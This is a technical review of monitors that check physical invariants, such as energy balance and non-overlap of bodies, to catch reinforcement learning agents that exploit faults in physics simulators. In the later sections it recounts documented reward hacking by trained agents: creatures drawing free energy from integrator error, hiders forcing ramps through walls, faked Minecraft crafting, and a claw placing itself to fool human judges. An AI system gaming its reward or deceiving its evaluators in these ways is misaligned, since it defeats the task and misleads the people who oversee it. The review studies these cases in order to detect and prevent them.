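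The two methods may have worked only together because the 1 mm threshold is larger than the clearance around the peg. Filtering removes the worst episodes, but a peg well inside the wall of the hole can still pass. Weighting gives the agent a reason to reduce these smaller overlaps. This doesn't explain why weighting alone did so badly, since it already gives deep overlaps very little weight. The five seeds varied only the test trials, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

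The baseline scored badly both when every success counted and when only clean ones did, which is also a little surprising. If it had mainly learned to push the peg through the wall, it should have scored well on the first measure. The agent may have used overlap to earn the reward for getting close without finishing the task, or the false contacts may have made learning harder. All four runs also used two other methods from the paper: a reward based on the distance between the parts' surfaces and a gradual increase in difficulty. The complete system later succeeded in 83% to 99% of attempts on a real robot, over 600 trials, but that result can't be credited to the overlap check alone.

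Later work used IndustReal as a baseline and chose a different response. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, penalize the agent at every step by

β × max(0, contact force − threshold),

where β sets the size of the penalty. This is a residual with a tolerance, used directly in the reward. The agent learns at which moment it pushed too hard, whereas a single weight for the whole episode treats every step alike. On a real robot with an 8 mm peg, policies trained with the penalty succeeded in 84% of 45 trials. Without it, they succeeded in 64% or 71%, depending on how stiff the arm's controller was. The aim was gentle contact rather than honest simulation, so this is only indirect evidence about exploitation. The penalty also has no limit of its own, and a reward bound would need another invariant that limits the contact force.

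### Monitors derived from proofs

An engineer who writes residuals by hand can leave something out. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) generate the monitor for a software-controlled physical machine from a formal model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. Engineers can prove that a model of such a machine is safe, but the proof applies to the real machine only while it behaves like the model.

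Their example is a water tank with a maximum level m. A controller sets the flow f, between −1 (draining) and 1 (filling), and acts again after at most ε seconds. To prevent an overflow before it next acts, it must choose f ≤ (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level. If x₀ is the level before a step, x₁ the level after it and t the time between them, the monitor checks that

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε,
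- x₁ = x₀ + f × t,
- x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 8, and the controller acts at least every 4 seconds. The largest safe flow is then (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5 litres per second. After 2 seconds at that flow, the level should be 9 litres. If the sensor shows 9.3, the monitor reports a violation, even though the tank is not close to overflowing. Checking the robot arm's energy balance similarly detects a step that is inconsistent with the physics, even when the states before and after it look normal.

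Mitsch and Platzer point out that checking only the safety condition, here that the level stays between 0 and m, would detect a violation only after the tank had overflowed. They therefore add a monitor that predicts whether the next state could be unsafe, and a safe fallback action for when it could. Predicting violations matters less in a simulator, because an overlap between simulated parts damages nothing and the training code can withhold the reward afterward.

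It is easy to make small mistakes when writing these conditions by hand. For example, the correct condition on the clock is 0 ≤ t, but someone might write t = 0 because the model resets the clock to 0 before each step, forgetting that it has been running since. Mitsch and Platzer avoid such errors by deriving the conditions with a theorem prover. The proof guarantees that the model could have produced any step the monitor accepts.

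Some simplifications make the monitor stricter than the model, so it can raise false runtime alarms. An exact equation such as x₁ = x₀ + f × t also needs a tolerance, since the model ignores some of the physics. In a simulator, the numerical method alone can break such equations. Over a step of h seconds at constant acceleration a, an object's exact displacement is vh + ½ah², where v is its initial speed. MuJoCo's simplest scheme gives vh + ah². With a = 3 m/s² and h = 0.01 s, the two differ by 0.15 mm, so a monitor with no tolerance would raise an alarm whenever the object accelerated.

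Mitsch and Platzer's monitors can rule out violations between readings only if we assume a limit on how far the real system can stray from the model. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) combined such monitors with formally verified controllers and tried them on ordinary robot hardware.

### Learning when the model fails

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, put these monitors inside the training loop. Before each action, the program checks whether the previous step agreed with the verified model. If it did, the agent may choose only actions proved safe under that model. If it didn't, the agent may choose any action, since the proof no longer justifies the restriction. They prove that as long as the model is accurate, the agent never enters an unsafe state, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

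In a simple simulation of one car following another, a policy trained with the monitors for 100,000 steps never crashed in runs from 12,848 starting states. A policy trained without them crashed in 10,492 of those runs. But the monitored policy wasn't very good at following. It lost the car ahead in 12,375 runs and kept a steady distance in only 473, compared with 72 for the policy trained without monitors.

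Fulton and Platzer then made the simulation disagree with the model by moving the cars 2 units closer together on a random 5% of steps. Policies trained with the monitors crashed from at most 7 starting states. In another version, the agent responded to a violation by setting aside its usual goal and trying to get closer to the states the model allows. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 with disturbances on half the steps, and from 3 to 2 with disturbances on 5%. These differences are small, and Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

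The method assumes that the environment is right and the model is wrong. In simulator exploitation the reverse is true, because the invariant describes real physics and the simulator breaks it. Letting the agent act freely after a violation would then give it time to explore the exploit. The replacement goal is more useful, since the reward during a violation could be the negative of the residual's size, and the agent would get the most reward by returning to a valid state. If normal rewards are positive, it would have no reason to leave again.

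The same monitors have other possible uses in training. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch suggests using them to check that a trained controller's environment still satisfies the assumptions made in training. He lists as an open problem how to detect differences between a simulator and the real world by comparing how close the controller comes to danger in each. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer proposes learning with several models at once when the correct one is unknown. For a simulated robot, these could be several versions of the contact physics.

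### Blocking the action in advance

A monitor can also stop the agent before it breaks a rule. *A runtime monitoring framework to enforce invariants on reinforcement learning agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2019) describes WISEML, a monitor that sits between the agent and its environment and checks each proposed action. The designer writes rules in four patterns: something never happens, something is always true, one event must come before another, or one event must follow another. Each rule applies only in a stated context, such as being next to water. In one mode, the monitor only changes the reward after a violation. In the other, it also blocks the action and either substitutes a safe one or has the agent choose another.

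Mallozzi and colleagues tested WISEML in small grid worlds where an agent had to cross two rooms without stepping into water. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for drowning, −0.1 for each blocked violation and −0.005 per step. They generated 30 worlds in each of five sizes and trained an agent ten times in each world with the monitors and ten times without, for 3,000 runs in all. With the monitors, the agent never drowned. It learned the task in 96% of runs in the smallest worlds and 66% in the largest, compared with 78% and 2% without the monitors.

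Some of that gain came from rules that directly helped the agent reach the goal. It had to switch on a light and open a door, and two of the five rules made it do so whenever it faced a switch that was off or a closed door. The experiment therefore can't show how much faster agents learn when a monitor only stops them from doing harm. WISEML can check an action in advance only because stepping forward into water always has the same result. When a violation comes from a simulator error, nobody knows in advance which actions will cause it.

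A simulator offers a way around this, because a program can usually save and restore its state. The wrapper could save the state, try the action, and, if an invariant failed, restore the state and get another action from the agent. No violation would reach the reward code. The agent could still reach a state where every action causes a violation, and the wrapper would then have to end the episode.

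Replacing a blocked action can also break the link between the agent's action and its reward, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) warn in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the agent proposes to ram the parts together, and the wrapper substitutes a gentle push that earns 90. The algorithm may then credit the 90 to ramming. Könighofer and colleagues recommend attaching the reward to the action that the environment carried out.

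## Do physics simulators keep the invariants?

All of these responses assume that violations are rare. If a correctly working simulator breaks an invariant at almost every step, the monitor will raise constant false alarms, and the reward bound will apply to almost none of the training. The size of these violations depends on the invariant, the simulator's settings and, above all, the time step.

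### Energy and the time step

A frictionless pendulum with no motor should keep the same energy forever. In a simulator the energy changes a little, because the simulator treats the acceleration as constant during each step. Engineers call this change integrator drift, because the formula that turns accelerations into new velocities and positions is called the integrator.

A 1 kg weight on a spring shows how much the integrator matters. If x is the displacement, v the velocity and ω the frequency in radians per second, the acceleration is −ω²x and the energy is ½v² + ½ω²x². The crudest integrator, explicit Euler, computes

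new v = v − hω²x, new x = x + hv.

When these go into the energy formula, the terms in xv cancel and leave

new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy.

With h = 0.01 s and ω = 10, the energy grows by 1% per step and is 2.7 times as large after one second.

MuJoCo doesn't offer this integrator. Its simplest scheme uses the new velocity to update the position, and for the spring this keeps the quantity

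energy − ½hω²xv

exactly constant. Since ω|xv| can never exceed the energy, the energy stays within about hω/2, here 5%, of a fixed value. It rises and falls on every swing but doesn't grow. A monitor with a tolerance of 2% would still raise false runtime alarms several times a second.

More complicated mechanisms don't always behave so well. MuJoCo's manual describes a pendulum model that diverges quickly under the simplest integrator and under the one recommended for most models. The model loses energy under another of the five integrators but conserves it well under RK4, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that calculates the forces several times per step. In one case, the recommended integrator enforces an invariant by design: the kinetic energy of a free body with no joints never rises when the body spins with no force on it.

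*GAUGE* (2026) compared several simulators with measurements of real objects. It found that NVIDIA's Isaac Sim reproduced the motion of an object on a turntable very closely, but every engine accumulated energy errors over a longer run, with energy-loss values from −0.041 to 0.034. Newton's cradle, in which a row of hanging balls passes momentum from one end to the other, was much harder to simulate. Isaac Sim and another engine, Newton, reached normalized momentum-transfer efficiencies of only 0.20 and 0.26, and Genesis produced no valid run. A check on total momentum might miss this fault, because a simulator can distribute momentum wrongly among the balls without changing the total.

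### Motors and friction

Constant energy is the wrong invariant for most robots, because motors add energy and friction removes it. The balance described earlier allows for this by requiring that the energy gained in a step never exceed the work done by the motors. If the engineer also knows how strongly each joint resists motion, the inequality becomes an equation, which can detect missing energy as well as extra energy. For one joint with damping coefficient b,

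change in energy = h × (torque × speed − b × speed²), approximately.

The equation is only approximate because the speed changes during the step. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, measured the error on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links. When they used the speed at the start of each step, the two sides differed on average by 0.0025 with a step of 0.05 seconds and by 0.0001 with a step of 0.01 seconds, so the error shrinks roughly with the square of the step length. If the power at the start and end of the step is averaged instead, the error shrinks with the cube of the step length.

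This small change had a large effect on recovering the balance from recorded motion when the damping was unknown. With the averaged power, the program recovered both damping coefficients to within 0.33% in 14 of 15 test settings. With the power at the start of the step, it found a clear answer in only 2 of the 15, and the damping was wrong by up to 96%. An engineer writing an energy check for a monitor should therefore use the average too, or the tolerance will have to cover an error that comes from the check itself.

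### Soft contacts and joint limits

Most robotics simulators allow small overlaps between objects. MuJoCo's developers argue that soft contacts are realistic, since all materials give way a little, and that they make the computation easier. Finding the exact forces for hard contacts with friction is NP-hard, so simulators that aim for hard contacts also have to approximate. However, soft constraints don't strictly rule out any position. According to MuJoCo's modelling guide, "in principle any configuration is feasible".

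The guide also gives a formula for how far a body sinks in when it comes to rest:

depth = a × (1 − s) × T².

Here a is the acceleration the body would have towards the surface without contact, s is the strength of the contact on a scale from 0 to 1, and T is a time constant for how quickly the simulator corrects an overlap. The formula assumes critical damping, which is the default. By default, T is 0.02 seconds and s rises from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. An object resting under gravity, with a = 9.81 m/s², therefore sinks into the surface by 0.2 to 0.4 mm.

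A harder push gives a deeper overlap. Suppose the 1 kg tool in the running example moves freely and presses against a fixed part. The table shows the overlap depth at rest with MuJoCo's default settings and the first term of the reward, 1/(d + 0.01).

| Force on the tool | Overlap at rest | First term of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9.81 N (its own weight) | about 0.4 mm | about 104 |
| 50 N | 1 mm | 111 |
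| 100 N | 2 mm | 125 |
| 250 N | 5 mm | 200 |
| 500 N | 10 mm | division by zero |

The invariant d ≥ 0 fails in every row, and the 1 mm tolerance chosen earlier covers only the first two. With a strong enough motor, an agent could get unlimited reward while the simulator worked as documented. An arm with more mass behind the tool would sink in less for the same force. On impact, any body can briefly go deeper than it does at rest.

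MuJoCo handles joint limits like contacts, so the same formula applies with angles in place of distances. A motor that would accelerate a free joint at 100 radians per second squared pushes it 0.002 radians past its limit. Reaching the running example's tolerance of 0.05 radians would take 2,500 radians per second squared, so the tolerance is ample in this case.

Other simulators have similar settings. Genesis World follows MuJoCo's convention for them, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* passes the user's stiffness and damping for each joint limit to MuJoCo. Bullet, an older engine, resolves contacts one at a time and enforces them with a spring-like correction, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021). *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) describes how each engine relaxes the physical laws of contact and finds that some common approximations can severely widen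 the gap between simulation and reality.

No table lists a normal overlap for each simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, points out that the chosen stiffness determines the overlap depth, so published figures can't be compared. Only two of the engines it covers have a depth reported in their own papers.

One of these is ComFree-Sim, which its developers tested by dropping 125 small blocks, balls and other simple shapes onto a flat box. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) reports that the average overlap rose with one user setting and fell with another, and that with suitable values it was similar to or lower than the overlap in a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. The shapes fell under their own weight, so the test provides little evidence about overlap when a robot presses hard on a part. Overlaps can be much larger than any in the table above,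 as with the false contacts in the PhysX engine that *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines.

### Using invariants to find simulator faults

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also ran the most direct test so far of whether invariants can reveal faults in reinforcement learning simulators. They used two kinds of invariant. The first is an expression that must equal zero at every step. For example, Acrobot reports each angle as a cosine and a sine, so cos² + sin² − 1 = 0. The second is a quantity that keeps its starting value, such as the energy of a pendulum with no motor or friction.

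Their program can recover a conserved quantity from recorded motion alone:

1. It lists every product of up to three of the observations, which gives 84 terms for Acrobot's six observations, counting the constant.
2. It calculates how much each term changes between an earlier and a later state.
3. It finds the weighted sum of terms that changes least.

The expression cos² + sin² − 1 is always zero, and so is anything multiplied by it. For Acrobot, this gives 14 independent answers that are true but give no information about the motion. The program removes them with exact algebra before step 3, and the weighted sum that remains is the energy. The program accepts a result only if that result varies less than a tenth as much as the next best candidate, so it should produce no answer for a system that conserves nothing.

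Screening a simulator for faults is simpler. It starts from a list of invariants that a trusted version satisfies, calculates their residuals in both the trusted and suspect versions, and tests statistically whether the suspect version's residuals are larger. It ignores residuals below 10⁻⁸ because stored numbers have limited precision.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael put 15 faults, one at a time, into their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher, a two-joint arm that reaches for a target. Seven were wrong constants, such as a link with a mass of 1.3 instead of 1. Others included a missing term in the equations of motion, a cruder integrator and two observations in the wrong order. For all 15 faults, the screen flagged exactly the invariants that the fault should break, and it flagged nothing in two copies without faults. For the wrong constants, a further step also identified which constant was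 wrong and its incorrect value.

With random noise of size 0.001 added to the observations, the screen located 12 of the 15. The noise-free result is probably the better guide for a training monitor, because the monitor can read the simulator's state directly.

Simpler methods did nearly as well on parts of the task. A test that compared raw observations from identical starting states detected all 15 faults even with noise, but couldn't identify the broken invariant. A standard statistical test applied to the invariants' residuals instead of the raw observations located 14. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a list of invariants, which is encouraging for engineers who write theirs by hand.

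To measure the screen's false-alarm rate, they compared healthy copies with each other 500 times in each of several settings, aiming for a rate of 1%. When each complete run counted as one piece of evidence, the worst rate was 1.4%, which is consistent with the target. When they split every run into four blocks and treated these as independent, the rate on Acrobot reached 2.6% with noise, and 10.2% without noise when they removed the 10⁻⁸ cutoff. Blocks from the same run aren't independent because they share a starting energy and drift together. For the same reason, a thousand runtime alarms in one episode aren't a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

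### What the invariants revealed in published simulators

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael then compared 350 pairs of published releases, covering 11 environments from Gymnasium and its predecessor Gym. They found no changes in the dynamics. All 275 pairs from the simpler environments matched bit for bit, and most of the 75 MuJoCo pairs differed by less than 10⁻¹⁴.

In 13 pairs, however, a double pendulum balanced on a cart ended up in very different positions. The system is chaotic, and a rounding difference of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the first step grew roughly tenfold every 32 steps. A monitor that compared training with a stored trajectory would raise false alarms, but one that checked an invariant about single steps would not.

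Checking the invariants also exposed an inconsistency in Gymnasium's Reacher environment. The fingertip's position should follow from the joint angles, but in the observations the two disagreed by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, far more than rounding would explain. The environment took the angles from after the physics step but the fingertip position from partway through it. The disagreement was too small to affect training, and one extra call to MuJoCo reduced it to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

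Acrobot had a more serious problem because Gymnasium simulates it in steps of 0.2 seconds, which is too long for its energy to be a useful check, even with RK4. The table gives the energy drift over 100 seconds, as a fraction of the energy, and the smallest error in a link's mass or length that the screen located.

| Time step | Energy drift | Smallest error located |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (as published) | 0.00355 | none, even at 30% |
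| 0.05 s | 0.0000042 | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 s | 0.000000015 | 0.1% or less |

At the published step, a 30% error in the mass raised the energy residual to 3.3 times its usual size, but the result narrowly missed the test's threshold for reporting a fault. The test used only eight runs of each version, so more runs might have detected the error. Comparing trajectories directly detected even a 1% error in a link's length immediately, but this method needs a correct version to compare against.

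The search correctly found no usable invariants for the legged robots Hopper and HalfCheetah. Motors, damping and contact all change a robot's energy, and the observations leave out its horizontal position. The search covered only equations between observations, so the result doesn't show that other invariants fail. For example, the requirement that bodies not overlap is an inequality, and a monitor can check it using distances that aren't in the observations. A monitor with the full simulator state could also try checking the energy balance, but it would have to account for the energy that soft contacts store and lose.

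### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance has to be larger than the simulator's ordinary errors and smaller than the errors the engineer wants to catch. For Acrobot's energy at the published time step, there may be no such tolerance. If there isn't, the engineer has to shorten the step or choose a different invariant.

The engineer can measure the ordinary errors by running policies known to behave properly, through the hardest contacts the task requires, and recording the largest residuals. These runs should use the same integrator, time step and contact settings as training. Repeating some of them with a shorter step helps to separate numerical error from faulty physics. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael shortened Acrobot's step from 0.2 to 0.05 seconds, the energy drift over 40 seconds fell from 0.00065 to 0.0000007. In a variant that leaves out one term of the equations, the drift stayed near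 0.00017 however short the step was. At 0.2 seconds, the ordinary drift is almost four times as large as the drift from the missing term, which is enough to hide it.

Published tolerances can be a starting point. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write physics simulations, allows momentum to change by up to 5% in a collision and requires an elastic collision to keep at least 95% of its kinetic energy. For soft bodies and fluids it uses weaker checks: energy must not appear from nowhere, speeds must stay limited, and bodies may overlap only within a contact tolerance. These tolerances suit a short demonstration better than an agent that can repeat the same collision. Twenty collisions that each added 5% would all pass, but together they would multiply the momentum by about 2.7.

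In the running example, the contact force is the main problem. If the task involves pressing with 100 newtons, a tolerance of 1 mm will cause constant false runtime alarms. Raising the tolerance above 2 mm prevents these alarms but raises the limit on the first reward term above 125. Stiffer contacts would allow a smaller tolerance, but MuJoCo normally requires the time constant T to be at least twice the time step. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the default T of 0.02 seconds is already the minimum. A step of 0.002 seconds allows a T of 0.004 seconds, which cuts the overlap at 100 newtons from 2 mm to less than 0.2 mm but takes five times as many physics steps. In September 2026, MuJoCo added an integrator that keeps stiffer contacts stable at long time steps, although its developers describe it as still under development.

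### Simulators that rule out overlap

An engineer can also choose a simulator that enforces the invariant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Midas*, built a robotics simulator on the Incremental Potential Contact method. It adds an energy term that rises steeply as two surfaces approach each other, so the resulting forces push them apart before they touch. While computing each step, it also checks the whole path of every surface, not only the end position, and prevents any movement that would make two surfaces cross, so a fast tool can't jump through a thin part between steps. The simulator enforces joint limits with the same kind of energy term.

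Chen and colleagues trained an agent to put a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with a radius of 40 mm, once in Midas and once in Bullet. After about 20 rounds of training, the agent succeeded in over 90% of attempts in Midas and about 75% in Bullet. After another 10 rounds, they ran 200 tests and recorded the cylinder's final position in each successful one. Its centre had to be within 5 mm of the container's centre, or the two would overlap. Every final position in Midas met this condition, but 95% of those in Bullet did not, so most of the Bullet agent's successes depended on an overlap. With a clearance of 1 mm, the Midas agent still succeeded in 85% of 100 tests.

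Bullet sometimes had the opposite problem of keeping parts too far apart. Its default collision margin of 1 mm stopped a 9 mm wide beam from entering a 10 mm notch, a case Midas handled without trouble. A monitor that checks only for overlaps would miss this kind of error.

These comparisons are from 2022 and used one older engine. Chen and colleagues measured each agent's success in the simulator that trained it, so we can't tell from the results which agent would do better on a real robot. The comparisons do show that a simulator can enforce non-overlap during training, so it doesn't have to be assumed. In such a simulator, the running example's d would stay above 0 without a tolerance, and the first reward term could never exceed 100.

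The guarantee depends on correct code, so an occasional independent check for overlap is still worthwhile. The path checks take extra computation, which Midas keeps manageable by treating rigid parts as bodies that can stretch or shear slightly. Preventing overlap doesn't make the energy correct, so the bound on the speed term would still need an energy invariant and a monitor to check it.

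## Does a violation mean that the agent is exploiting the simulator?

A runtime alarm shows that an invariant has failed, but it doesn't establish that the agent gained anything. Simulators have broken physical laws in ways that only lowered the agent's reward. Agents have also exploited their environments without breaking any physical law.

### Recorded exploits

Many well-documented cases of simulator exploitation come from evolutionary search, in which a program scores a set of candidates and makes new ones by varying the best. The score plays the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such cases from the researchers who ran the experiments.

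In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks to swim, walk and jump. His simulator at first used a simple Euler integrator, and some swimmers gained free energy by twitching small body parts very quickly. If this was the explicit Euler method described earlier, twitching five times as fast makes the percentage gain in energy per step 25 times as large. The jumpers found a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Sims still offers a video of outtakes with such "unexpected methods of cheating" in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*.

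A later project evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them back out let them vibrate quickly across the floor.

Lehman and colleagues also describe how a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put every atom at the same point. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, the evolved controller produced a braking force so large that its value rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle stop. Robots in the video game NERO learned to wiggle up vertical walls through a bug in the game engine.

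Reinforcement learning has produced similar cases. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, and *AI Finds A Way* reports that the hiders forced ramps through the wall by pushing them into the corner of the play area at the right angle. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, a move that became known as box surfing. Packt Hub adds that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

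Another agent learned to play Minecraft, where a player makes tools by combining materials. If the player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory without being made. This item is useless, but the reward code counted it. The agent collected rewards for crafting tables it had never built, and without a real one it couldn't make a pickaxe.

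Some simulators are neural networks. One agent trained inside a learned imitation of the game Doom found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made their fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

Better training can also expose simulator faults that weaker agents miss. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned the training settings automatically, and one of their agents, controlling the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, broke its MuJoCo simulation. Co-author Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay, *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, attributes much exploitation to over-optimization, in which odd features of a simulator make powerful behaviour possible. The essay doesn't name the physical law that failed in the HalfCheetah case, so the table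 below omits it.

### Which invariants would have failed?

Nobody ran an invariant monitor on these cases, so the right-hand column is inferred from the published descriptions. The last four rows are explained below.

| Exploit | Invariant that would have failed |
|---|---|
| Swimmers gain energy by twitching | Energy gained is at most the work done by the joints |
| Jumpers knock themselves into the air | The same energy balance |
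| Soft robots vibrate across the ground | Bodies do not overlap the ground |
| Carbon atoms share one point | Atoms keep a minimum distance |
| Aircraft stops with zero braking force | Change in momentum equals force times time |
| Hiders push ramps through a wall | Bodies do not overlap the walls |
| Minecraft item appears without crafting | An item appears only when its materials are used up |
| Robots walk up walls | A specific rule: robots stay on the floor |
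| Fireballs vanish in a learned model | A specific rule: fireballs fly until they hit something |
| Seekers surf on boxes | A specific rule: agents push themselves only while on the floor |
| StarCraft units leave the battlefield | A specific rule: the agent controls its units at every step |
| Tall creatures fall over instead of walking | None |
| Humanoid slides on its hips | None |

General laws about energy, momentum and overlap would have caught most of the faults in physics code, but not box surfing. The agents in hide-and-seek move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are on the ground. A seeker standing on a box can therefore hold the box and push itself along, taking the box with it. In reality, the seeker's feet would push the box backward as hard as they pushed the seeker forward. Box surfing would pass an energy check, because the push would count as work done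 by the agent's motors. It would fail a check that every force has an equal and opposite one, but so would every ordinary step, since the agents always move this way.

Only a rule written for this game would distinguish box surfing from normal play, and an engineer who had thought of that rule would probably have built it into the simulator. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers expected hiding, chasing and fort-building, but not box surfing. OpenAI reports that it didn't know its environment supported some of the strategies the agents discovered.

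The StarCraft case is similar. The agents could control their units only within a certain area of the battle, and they learned to run out of it. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought quite well. No physical law was involved, but a single comparison per step could have detected the change of control.

### Exploits with correct physics

Sims's first walking creatures show how an agent can defeat the purpose of a task while the simulator works correctly. He scored each creature on its average speed over ground during a ten-second life. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Falling turns potential energy into kinetic energy, so an energy balance would have held throughout. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

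A later experiment scored jumping by the height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole, kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than those of earlier creatures. The researcher noticed the scores first, then found the cause by watching the creatures move.

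The sliding humanoid comes from an experiment that removed the usual minimum height for the torso. The robot fell over at once and used its hips to propel itself, with its feet almost never touching the ground. *AI Finds A Way* lists this among exploits of environmental weaknesses, but the height limit was a rule of the task, and nothing in the account suggests that the physics was wrong.

Other agents exploited only the reward, as the boat-racing agent mentioned earlier did. In StarCraft, agents earned reward for damaging the enemy's shields, which regenerate over time, so they let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Human judges scored a simulated claw from video, and it learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The monitor would have raised no alarm in any of these cases, so a run without alarms is no evidence that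 the agent is doing the task.

The cases can't be used to estimate how many exploits a monitor would catch. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and nobody could have submitted an exploit that went unnoticed.

### Violations without exploitation

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* provides the best evidence about violations that don't benefit the agent. It presents SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step while a robot policy is tested in simulation. Because the study examines evaluation rather than training, it can't show how often an agent would learn to exploit a fault. But it does show how often faults occur under policies that have no incentive to cause them.

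In one test, the policy LingBot-VA puts a can into a basket and lets go. Within a single 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the test counts as a failure. The can weighs 10 grams, so it has gained about 2.4 joules without any work from the robot, which any reasonable energy check would flag.

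SimuGuard looks for this kind of unexplained motion in three stages:

1. It finds an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 milliseconds, and either fly free for a moment or keep colliding violently with its container.
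2. It rules out falls. An object that drops a height z reaches a speed of √(2gz), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast. After a drop of 20 cm, the threshold is about 3 metres per second.
3. It rules out motion passed on by the robot, such as bread moving inside a basket that the robot is pushing.

The second stage matters in tasks where robots drop things. In one that involves throwing bottles into a bin, it removed all 20 events the first stage had flagged.

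SimuGuard looks for the cause by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and repeating every recorded motor command from the start. This reproduces the original episode bit for bit. Starting from a saved state doesn't work in PhysX once bodies have touched, because the new trajectory drifts from the old one by millimetres or centimetres. The monitoring wrapper shown earlier logs only the state just before a failure, so it would also need to store the seed and all the commands to allow this replay.

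SimuGuard can then repeat the episode with one solver setting changed. The most informative setting was the maximum speed at which PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart. The researchers limited it to 1 metre per second, for the ejected object only, from 0.1 seconds before the fault to 0.2 seconds after. With this limit, 21 of 40 failed episodes that had an ejection, across five tasks, became successes.

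The cause was a false contact. When the can shot out, PhysX reported that it overlapped the basket by a median of 21.5 mm. But in the 35 episodes the researchers traced, the pieces involved were actually a median of 15 mm apart. The distance calculation in PhysX 5.3.1 rejects triangles below a fixed size, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below it. The calculation then stops early and returns the wrong points. Changing only this size limit removed all 20 false contacts the researchers recomputed and left 4 real ones unchanged.

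An engineer could narrow down such a fault by running several checks at once. The check on the gap reported by PhysX would fail, an independent measurement of the shapes would show no overlap, and the energy balance would also show an error. Together, these results would suggest that the fault is in the collision code.

### A script that triggers the same fault

The benchmark, RoboTwin, comes with scripted demonstrations that follow a fixed plan using the exact positions of the objects. The scripts don't learn, so they can't have learned an exploit, but they trigger the same fault. On the can task, the demonstration failed from 22 starting layouts. Sixteen of those failures contained an ejection, and 13 became successes when the researchers replayed them with the speed limit.

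LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, can violate invariants before the policy acts. Of its 2,000 stored starting states, 650 place objects inside the floor or a table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second, and they come to rest before the policy moves. The policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes that began from these states and 94.8% of the others. An overlap monitor would raise a false alarm at the start of every affected episode unless it waited for the objects to settle.

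LingBot-VA does not appear to have been exploiting the ejections, because they do not seem to have helped it. Of its 44 failures on the five tasks, 40 contained an ejection. On the can task, it succeeded in 16 of 37 episodes with an ejection (43%) and in 51 of 53 without one (96%).

### How often the flags are right

Five robotics engineers watched 40 clips of flagged events from the can task, mixed with 20 difficult clips that SimuGuard had not confirmed. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 flagged clips and none of the other 20. They also judged that the robot had been acting sensibly just before 38 of the 40 flagged events.

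With the same thresholds, SimuGuard did much worse on two other platforms. Only 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo contained a real fault, according to a review of 100 flagged episodes on each, weighted by type. Many of the false flags on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding on a table and a piece of fruit that started the episode inside its plate. Only 1 of 39 checks on these two kinds of event found a real fault. The tool missed few faults, since a reviewer found only one across 200 unflagged episodes.

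Contact depth helped separate real faults from false flags on RoboDojo. Of the flagged contacts that were checked, 8 of the 62 shallower than 3 mm were real faults, compared with 24 of the 38 deeper ones. Discarding the shallower ones raised the share of correct flags from 30% to 65% and kept 71% of the real faults.

But depth alone works poorly. On RoboLab, the researchers compared SimuGuard with three simple rules, each adjusted to flag the same share of episodes (15.9%).

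| Rule | Flags that were real faults | Real faults found |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Highest speed | 20% | 65% |
| Largest change of velocity in one step | 19% | 62% |
| Deepest overlap | 13% | 34% |

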